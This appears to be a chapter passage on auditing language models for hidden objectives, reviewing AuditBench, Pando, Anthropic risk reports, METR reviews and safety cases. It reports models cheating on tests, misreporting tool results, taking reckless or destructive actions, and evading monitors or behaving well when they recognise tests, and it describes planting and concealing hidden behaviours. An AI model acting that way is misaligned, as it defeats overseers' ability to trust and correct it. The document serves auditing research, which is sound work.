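*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes the best-known game with human auditors, which took place at Anthropic. The researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where the scoring is faulty. To do this, they trained it on made-up documents about biases in those programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some that appeared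 in the documents but not in its later training. Further training taught it not to reveal the objective.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to elicit behavior that would reveal the objective, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective.

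Access to the model's internals may not explain the difference, because the winning teams also had the training data, which contained the documents about reward models. Outside auditors seldom get training data. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

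Games like this are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Other researchers at Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI investigators in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger game built around an AI investigator.

### AuditBench

The game has 56 target models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

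Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To plant the behaviour, they trained the model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 fictional documents that described it. To teach concealment, they collected prompts that had got the model to confess and trained it to give unrevealing answers instead. A stricter version also penalised the original confessions, and those models confessed less often.

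The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with a target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, with 16 runs for each target.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box techniques raised this considerably:

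| Technique | What it makes the target do | Success when the investigator wrote the prompts | Success when another model wrote many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a piece of raw text outside any chat | About 35% | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write the user's next message | About 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen | About 35% | 51.6% |

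These techniques probably work because the concealment training mostly covers what the model writes as the assistant. A model that denies favouring Anthropic's staff may still, when it has to write the user's message, write one in which the user claims to work at Anthropic. The investigator then knows what to ask about next.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools. Three read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words. The other two steered the model by adding a chosen direction to its activations, to make it more honest or more likely to confess. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

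| Target's training | Success with a white-box tool, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, milder concealment | Stayed at about 34% |
| Documents, stricter concealment | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations, stricter concealment | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

So, on average, white-box tools helped with one of the four kinds of target, but results varied widely between tools. The activation oracle and steering towards confession did best, while steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

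The success of the best black-box tool, text completion, also depended on how the target was trained. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the first kind of document-trained target and 82.6% with the second, which implies only about 31% on targets trained with conversations. Having a model continue raw text is a good way to recover documents it has memorised, so this tool suited half of the targets unusually well. On the hardest targets, which combined training on conversations with strict concealment, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

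Black-box techniques also did better in a smaller game. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. Prefilling and user sampling let an AI auditor discover the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of model. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the auditor's guesses, but by less. A model asked directly for its secret can refuse without using it, so the activations may contain little trace of the secret.

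### Why good evidence failed to help

Some tools produced informative evidence in separate tests but made no difference when the investigator had them. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and looked for its causes in the records of individual runs.

The investigator often hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called it. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it tended to pick words the target would have written anyway. This is why the same techniques did much better when another model generated a varied batch of prompts and gave the investigator the results.

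Tools could also distract the investigator from things it would otherwise have done well. In some runs, the investigator had summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated system that puts models into difficult scenarios. Investigators that read these summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They became much better at finding a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Steering targets towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

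The investigator sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when it had the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries clearly described a model becoming more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

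Tools were most useful when they prompted the investigator to ask a question it wouldn't otherwise have asked. One target model, trained on documents, was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of the two best black-box tools.

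Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors can easily check a hypothesis but struggle to come up with the right one. Results from CHIVE, the test of causal explanations described earlier, suggested the opposite, probably because its investigators could already see the odd behaviour. An auditor who has never seen the report-drafting model play down a finding has to think of that possibility before she can test for it.

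### When the model won't explain itself

An auditor who seems to benefit from a white-box tool might have learned the same thing by asking the model a better question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. To control for it, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to known rules, and varied whether the models explained those rules truthfully.

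Each model saw ten facts about a case and made its decision using a rule based on one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, and its rule might have been to do so when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give confident but false reasons based on other facts, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

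An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted 90 more. It had either the ten decisions alone, the decisions plus the model's own explanations of them, or the decisions plus the output of one white-box tool. The table shows the share of predictions it got right.

| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
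| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, no white-box tool worked better than asking them for an explanation. When their explanations were untruthful, gradient-based tools added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the best was relevance patching, a refinement of the ordinary gradient. The other white-box tools made little or no difference. Zhong and colleagues gave each agent either the explanations or a tool's output, never both, so whether a tool adds anything to a truthful explanation remains untested in this experiment.

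Gradients did best, which is a little surprising because they are among the oldest and simplest methods of feature attribution. Zhong and colleagues measured how much each tool's readings depended on whether a fact was part of the model's rule. Whether the fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens, where 47% depended on which fact it was. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had registered the level of oversight, which the model would do whether or not oversight affected its decision.

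Accuracy may understate how much the gradient tools helped. On models with no explanation training, agents scored 78 out of 100 for naming the right facts with relevance patching, and 62 without any tool. They had more trouble working out the exact thresholds and combinations, but an auditor might not need those. If she learns that a model's willingness to break a rule depends on whether logging is on, that is a serious finding even if she doesn't know the exact threshold for risk.

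Better prompts and formatting for the agent helped little. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the agent. After 78 attempts, the best version predicted 1 to 2 points more accurately than relevance patching alone, and it had found no new kind of useful signal.

### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a bound on how much any tool can improve predictions. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the ten decisions and the model's explanation, and $A_1$ its accuracy when it also has the tool's output. The tool can't make this predictor worse, and its benefit has a ceiling:

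$$A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

$I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has the rest of the information learns from the tool's output about the model's decision on a new case. It is measured in nats, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains about 0.693 nats.

The reasoning behind this kind of bound is fairly short. Suppose a predictor thinks the model will answer "yes" with probability $p$, and seeing the tool's output changes this to $q$. Her chance of guessing right can't rise by more than the distance between $p$ and $q$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that distance:

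$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probability has changed. The bound follows since the average KL over all cases is the mutual information, and an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

For example, a tool that supplies 0.005 nats can add at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points. Since 0.005 nats is less than 1% of the information in a balanced decision, even a tool that reveals very little could in principle produce a gain like the one from relevance patching. A gain of 10 points would require at least 0.02 nats, four times as much.

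A tool can also provide information without improving accuracy. If it moves the predictor's estimate from 90% to either 85% or 95%, she will guess "yes" either way, as she would have without it. But a real agent may gain more than the bound, because it isn't the best possible predictor. The tool might reveal a pattern in the ten decisions that the agent had overlooked.

If the decisions and the explanation determine what the model will do, the mutual information is zero and no tool can help. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which explanations are truthful. In the experiment, agents who received false explanations named one of the false reasons in 21.8% of cases, against 15.2% expected by chance. They were only slightly less accurate than agents without an explanation, perhaps because the ten real decisions often contradicted the false explanation.

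### What developers look for before release

Developers also use these tools on models with no planted behaviour, where there is no known answer to check the findings against. The clearest examples here come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company "experimented with" using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate the model. The company investigated several behaviours, including the model misreporting results from tools it had called and unexpectedly switching languages.

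Much of this work concerns whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If it does, good behaviour in an audit may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated that the model had identified a situation as a test, although it hadn't written this anywhere. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated its behavioural audits. This gives stronger evidence than reading the representations, because it shows how the model behaves when they are weaker.

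In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. "Aware" is a strong word for something inferred from activations, but if the inference is right, it is useful to a developer, because a model that doesn't recognise a forbidden action needs a different remedy from one that recognises it and takes it anyway.

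By November, Anthropic was reporting such readings as statistics. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored high enough to suggest that the model had privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema quotes these numbers and complains that the card barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism seems fair, because a reader who learns that 43% of the transcripts are suspect still doesn't know how much worse the model might behave when it thinks the situation is real. The percentages also depend on a judge linking activations to choices, and the tools in CHIVE hardly ever revealed such links reliably.

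Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards this kind of work. In an update on 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team used to work mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of incidents, alongside more basic research. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

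Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the shift besides the growing difficulty of monitoring what models write. First, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to establish why. Second, these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. The task differs from the one in AuditBench because investigators already know what the model did and want to know the reason. AuditBench's poor results for white-box tools therefore don't settle whether the tools help investigate incidents. CHIVE is closer to this kind of investigation, and its results weren't encouraging either.

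### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

A planted behaviour comes from short training with a single purpose, while a real fault may develop over months of training on many tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this difference could make their models easier to audit. They cite work showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A naturally occurring fault might be more spread out.

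There is direct evidence that the way a secret is planted in a model can inflate the results of white-box tools. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even when it wasn't relevant, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on one type of model. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A benchmark that skipped this step could greatly overstate how well a tool would work in practice.

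The same objection also applies to black-box tools. Text completion did best in AuditBench on models that had memorised documents describing their own behaviour, and no developer would write such documents about a fault it didn't know it had. Prefilling and user sampling exploit gaps left by quick training in concealment. A future model that concealed its aims more thoroughly might not have these gaps.

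In AuditBench, stricter concealment made white-box tools less useful than chat alone. That result gives little support so far to the hope that these tools will be especially useful on models that conceal their behavior. Most white-box tools also failed in Pando, even though the rules were simple and the relevant facts were clearly labeled. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that can't recover a rule under those conditions probably won't succeed in a harder, real audit.

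This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because planted behaviours may also put some tools at a disadvantage. Both benchmarks used ready-made sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models, so they may have no feature for a rule that the model learned later. Anthropic could avoid this problem with Claude Mythos Preview because, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, it trained the autoencoder on a snapshot of that model from late in its training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI investigators equipped with a newer tool, natural-language autoencoders, outperformed baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model and could succeed without its training data.

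Real audits can't replace the planted tests, because a developer that finds three problems doesn't know how many it has missed. A sensible compromise is to plant behaviours in many ways and distrust any tool that works with only one of them. If AuditBench had included only document-trained models with mild concealment, white-box tools would have looked like a modest but clear success.

### Would human auditors do better?

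AuditBench, Pando and the other recent experiments all used AI investigators, mainly because human studies are expensive, so they provide little direct evidence about people. By the usual statistical standards, detecting an improvement from 40.2% to 46.9% would take about 850 audits in each group, while detecting an improvement as large as the best black-box tool's would take about 75. Because human teams work for days at a time, only the smaller experiment could conceivably be run with them.

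People might use the tools better than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An expert with a year's experience of sparse autoencoders would probably use them more often than Haiku, which ignored them in two-thirds of audits, and she might recognise cheating on programming tests from features that Haiku passed over. Stronger AI investigators might also do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful packaging of tools to matter less as investigators improve.

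But people seem to share some of the investigator's failings. The student-dropout experiment showed that they also often skip an AI's explanation. People are also likely to find raw white-box output even harder to handle than an AI investigator does. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the autoencoder and the activation oracle several times before it was short and clear enough for the investigator to use.

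A human overseer will more often read an AI auditor's report than look at activations herself. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied how such reports use internal evidence. A small language model wrote reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Depending on the condition, it could cite notes about the passage, readings from inside another model that had processed the passage, or both. Five reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

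| Evidence available to the AI auditor | Correctness | Support from the passage | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 2.13 |

Reports written with internal readings cited more than twice as many pieces of evidence but tied their claims less closely to the text. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful to reviewers, though they also had more evidence to draw on. The task was a poor fit for white-box tools because anyone can interpret a policy passage by reading it. A stronger auditor might also have used the readings more carefully.

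Yoo also secretly gave the auditor internal readings from the wrong passage. Of the 60 reports it then wrote, 39 reached largely correct conclusions but seriously misused the irrelevant readings to support them. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A safety officer who checked only the conclusions would have approved most of these reports, and the long lists of citations might have reassured her. She needs a way to confirm that a reading came from the model and case in question before she interprets it.

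## What can interpretability contribute to a safety case?

Deciding whether a developer should release a model or a hospital should install it requires weighing an auditor's findings against everything else known about the model, including how staff will use it and what would happen if it failed. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

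*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them later, including car making, healthcare and high-rise building. A regulator sets a goal and the company has to argue that it has met that goal, which leaves room for different designs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

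### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the CT tool is safe enough to reorder the emergency worklist at this hospital". The evidence might be a trial on 5,000 of the hospital's own scans. The argument explains why that evidence supports the claim, for instance because the trial scans came from the same scanners and kinds of patient as the scans the tool will process in use. A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. If the hospital has bought a new scanner since the trial, the trial results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

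A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that bases the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. A developer would make the same mistake by concluding that a model has no hidden aims just because the interpretability team found nothing.

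Small doubts also add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a fragment of a case about cyber misuse that had only seven components. To be 95% confident in the overall claim, they had to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since

$$0.993^7\approx 0.95$$

They doubt that anyone could reach such confidence about uncertain future events. But the calculation assumes that the claim needs all seven components and that each could fail independently. A case with alternative lines of support can tolerate weaker parts. For example, if either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

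### A case that a model has no hidden aims

If the developer of the language model behind the hospital's overnight agent wants to argue that the model has no dangerous hidden aims, it must first decide what kind of aim it means. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues an unwanted goal in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, in which the goal appears only in some. A model that plays down findings only when the referring doctor expects a normal scan has context-dependent misalignment. Coherent misalignment is probably more dangerous, but auditors have more chances to notice it.

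The case might have four steps:

| Step | Main evidence | Possible defeater | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training was unlikely to produce a hidden aim | Review of the training tasks, experience with similar models | The new model is far more capable than the old ones | Some reassurance from inspecting earlier models |
| Nobody has found a hidden aim | Simulated scenarios, monitored use by staff | The tests left out the situation that triggers it | Direct evidence from searching the model's activations |
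| The model didn't fool the tests | It performs badly when told to keep a secret | It recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason | A check on the tests, or a reason to doubt them |
| People would catch harmful actions in time | Monitoring, limits on access, human review | The model's written reasoning leaves out its plan | Probes that raise an alarm during use |

If researchers search a model for hidden aims and find none, the strength of that direct evidence depends on how reliably they have found such aims when they were present. Researchers can also use interpretability to check behavioural tests, which is less demanding. For example, they can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether it behaves worse. If it doesn't, that is reassuring only if the suppression worked.

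Interpretability can also give people a reason to doubt a safety case. For example, Anthropic's readings on Claude Mythos 5.2 weakened the evidence from its good behaviour in audits it seemed to have recognised as tests. A tool that misses most problems can still be useful for this, because one well-supported finding may be enough to overturn an argument. But a tool would have to miss very few problems to establish that a model has no hidden aims.

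### What a clean audit is worth

Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a hidden aim before the audit, $d$ the audit's detection rate and $f$ its rate of false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean audit is

$$P(\text{hidden aim}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim. An audit with a 50% detection rate passes 25 of those 50. If it also raises false alarms on 5% of the other 950, it passes about 902 of them. So 25 of the roughly 927 models that pass have a hidden aim, or 2.7%. The table gives the results for other detection rates, with the same 5% prior and 5% false alarm rate.

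| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% | 17% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |

A clean audit with 50% detection only about halves the risk of a hidden aim. That detection rate is a reasonable assumption, since the investigator in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs with the best tool. The 5% prior is made up, and nobody knows the right figure for a real model. For any prior, though, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by $(1-d)/(1-f)$, where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. The value of a clean result therefore depends mostly on how many hidden aims the audit misses and hardly at all on false alarms. False alarms do greatly reduce the value of an alarm. Even with 95% detection, an alarm would be wrong half the time here, so it should lead to an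 investigation before any conclusion.

A second audit with the same 50% detection rate would lower the risk from 2.7% to 1.4% if its misses were independent of the first audit's, but it wouldn't lower the risk at all if it missed exactly the same models. A white-box audit can therefore be worth doing even if it doesn't detect more models than a behavioural audit, as long as it catches some that the behavioural audit misses. This is probably the best argument for including interpretability in a safety case today. Developers would have to measure how much the two audits' misses overlap, because this can't be worked out from detection rates alone.

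Doubt about the detection rate can also make a clean audit much less reassuring. Suppose a developer measured 95% detection on its test models but thinks there is an even chance that the rate for its new model is only 20%. A clean audit then leaves a 2.3% chance of a hidden aim, which is much closer to the result for a mediocre audit than to the 0.3% for a good one.

### Why detection rates may not transfer

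Developers have measured detection rates on only a small number of test models. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes several exercises with deliberately misaligned models. In one, an automated audit identified 7 of 10 models with unusual behaviours. In another, Anthropic trained four models to be subtly misaligned, and the audit rated them worse than their normal counterparts. In a third, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging two harmless ones.

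These results are encouraging, but an audit that detects only 37% of such models would still catch three in a row about one time in twenty. An audit would have to catch 59 test models in a row to rule out a detection rate below 95% at the usual 5% significance level.

The test models were also weaker than the model Anthropic wanted to assess, and Anthropic worked extensively to make the fault hard to discover in only one major exercise. A more capable model might conceal an aim better or recognise that it is under audit. An aim that nobody planted may also be harder to find, and AuditBench shares this limitation.

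In its next exercise, described in April 2026, Anthropic trained a model to introduce bugs into code only after several sessions that shared an external memory file. The alignment audit missed the problem. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actions detected it, and its checks on training data flagged the examples that had taught the behaviour. Anthropic says auditing had succeeded in all its previous exercises, although it mentions the three misses out of ten in a footnote.

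Anthropic argued that a real model with this fault wouldn't have caused harm in the company's current work, because nothing there would have triggered it. That is reasonable, but it holds only while the work stays the same. If a hospital gave its overnight agent a permanent memory file so that it could learn the surgeons' preferences, the change might create a trigger that no audit had covered.

### Anthropic's risk reports

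Anthropic's published reports are among the few real documents that resemble safety cases for frontier models. They mainly concern sabotage, where a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of the reports.

| Subject of report | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Role of interpretability | METR's involvement |
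|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (October 2025) | Very low, but not completely negligible | No significant role | Reviewed the report |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Very low, but not negligible | One of several lines of evidence, and a check on tests | Agreed with the rating, but doubted part of the argument |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Very low, but higher than before | Mainly a check on tests | A METR staff member attacked the monitoring system to find weaknesses |

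Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations. It relied heavily on the model's limitations. Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 often failed at tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company didn't use interpretability tools "in any significant way", but hoped that they would later provide firmer assurance that models weren't undermining its evaluations.

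The outside review of the pilot was useful before METR reached a verdict. METR's questions revealed misunderstandings inside Anthropic about whether training had discouraged models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. Such training could undermine any argument that relied on reading that text. Anthropic says its work with METR sped up some changes to its practices.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended interpretability work. They thought this would probably have revealed a coherent misaligned goal that was active in many situations, but didn't expect it to reveal one that was active only in situations they hadn't studied. Anthropic also ran most of its important behavioural tests both with and without suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. But it said it didn't understand its models' internal states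 well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them, and compared this to neuroscientists' inability to rule out deception in people.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) endorses the overall rating. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios and wanted a deeper analysis of how this changed their behaviour, so Anthropic's suppression experiments had evidently not settled the matter. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

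METR gave no separate verdict on the interpretability work, so its agreement with the rating is little evidence of how good that work was. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have that evidence. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, a condition METR hopes to remove in future.

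By April, some of the older arguments had weakened. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6 that Anthropic gave less weight to its good experience with earlier models. Anthropic no longer assumed that the model lacked the technical skill to cause harm, and argued mainly that the model couldn't do so reliably without being detected. Anthropic had also discovered that an error had let its scoring programs see the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. It didn't know whether this had made the reasoning less trustworthy.

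Anthropic filled the gap mostly by monitoring how its own staff used the model, rather than with interpretability. In real work, an assessor can't be misled by a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. Anthropic used interpretability mainly to check the artificial tests. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic counted this as some evidence against a hidden problem, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal one, and that it hadn't used the method in its most realistic tests.

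Anthropic published its next company-wide report in August. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that month. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

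Outside reviewers don't always endorse Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from AI that automates research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating.

### Google DeepMind's argument from inability

A developer can argue that a model couldn't act on a hidden aim even if it had one, and so avoid having to prove anything about the model's aims. In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a safety case of this kind for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while deceiving its overseers. They reasoned that a model must be able to get around oversight and understand its own situation to scheme this way, so they built five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second. None of the frontier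 models they tested showed concerning levels of either ability, so they considered those models almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument doesn't rely on interpretability, which makes it easier to check. Its main weaknesses are that the tests may be too narrow or that a model may deliberately do badly on them. Interpretability could help with the second problem if it revealed that a model represented the correct answer internally but didn't give it.

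The larger problem is that models keep improving. In a test where a model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, earlier Claude models almost never succeeded when they reasoned at length. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. That rate is still low, but the increase weakens the argument that models are unable to scheme. Preliminary results from METR also suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently when they didn't write out their reasoning. Once a model can scheme, its developer has to argue that it isn't inclined to or that other safeguards would stop it.

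Stephen Barrett, who also led the work on confidence in safety cases, led an external review of the DeepMind case that came out in April 2026. A later study of decision-making, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), drew on it. Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company that wanted a frontier model to write code for robots that work alongside people. Such a company needs a safety case for its whole product, which could include a case for the model. They point out that frontier developers don't currently provide customers with cases they can use in this way. The hospital would have the same problem with its overnight agent.

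### Does the person who decides understand the case?

An executive can approve a good safety case without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues think this is becoming more likely because developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write their documents. In the past, people who wrote a good safety case usually came to understand the system in the process. A case written by a language model may read just as well even if no one has understood the system.

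They hold that a decision-maker has to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, arguments and evidence
- the system in its context, which for the overnight agent includes the hospital's IT and the staff who rely on it
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong and who is accountable
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives, such as letting the agent draft reports but not reorder scans.

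A safety officer might fully understand the first three and still decide badly because she has overlooked a safer way to use the agent.

She records her understanding in a Personal Understanding Statement, which is a small safety case. Its main claim is that she understands enough to make this decision. She supports this by demonstrating five capabilities for each of the four things. The table applies the five capabilities to the interpretability evidence for the overnight agent, using made-up tests.

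| Capability | Possible test for the safety officer |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how a clean search of the model's activations supports the claim that it has no hidden aim |
| Explain | Tell the night staff in her own words what the audit did and didn't cover |
| Predict | Say what happens to the case if the audit's detection rate is 50% instead of 95% |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible summary of the audit that an AI has written |
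| Revise | Say what evidence she would need before giving the agent a permanent memory |

She doesn't have to understand everything herself. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which she knows what role a piece of evidence plays and can give good reasons to trust the people who produced it. This is essential for interpretability because few hospital officers will ever be able to assess a sparse autoencoder.

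She must also list what she doesn't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. She doesn't need to know how researchers labelled a model's features, for example, if the case would stand without those labels. But if she doesn't know whether the audit's detection rate applies to this model, she must find out, justify relying on someone else's judgement, or decline to approve the agent. This goes well beyond EU law, which requires that overseers be able to understand a system but doesn't require anyone to test whether they do.

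Barrett and colleagues tried their method on the robotics scenario and on the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligent AI. They devised tests for all five capabilities and all four things a decision-maker must understand. The work also led them to revise the imagined system and the decision, which suggests that applying the method can improve a safety case before anyone signs it.

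But nobody took the tests, so it is unknown how long they would take, whether executives would tolerate them and, most importantly, whether people who pass make better decisions. The Minecraft experiments are a reason for caution, because the explanation that best helped people predict their AI partner didn't help them build a house with it any faster. Researchers could test whether passing leads to better decisions by giving safety officers a set of safety cases, some with planted flaws, and checking whether those with high test scores reject more of the bad cases without rejecting more of the good ones.

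### Should deployment require interpretability evidence?

The strongest reason to require interpretability evidence in a safety case is that behavioural tests are least informative about the most worrying models. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass any number of them, so adding more of the same kind wouldn't help much. Arguments that a model is unable to cause serious harm are also getting weaker as models improve. If developers had to examine their models' internals before release, they would have more reason to improve interpretability tools and to give outside reviewers the access needed to use them.

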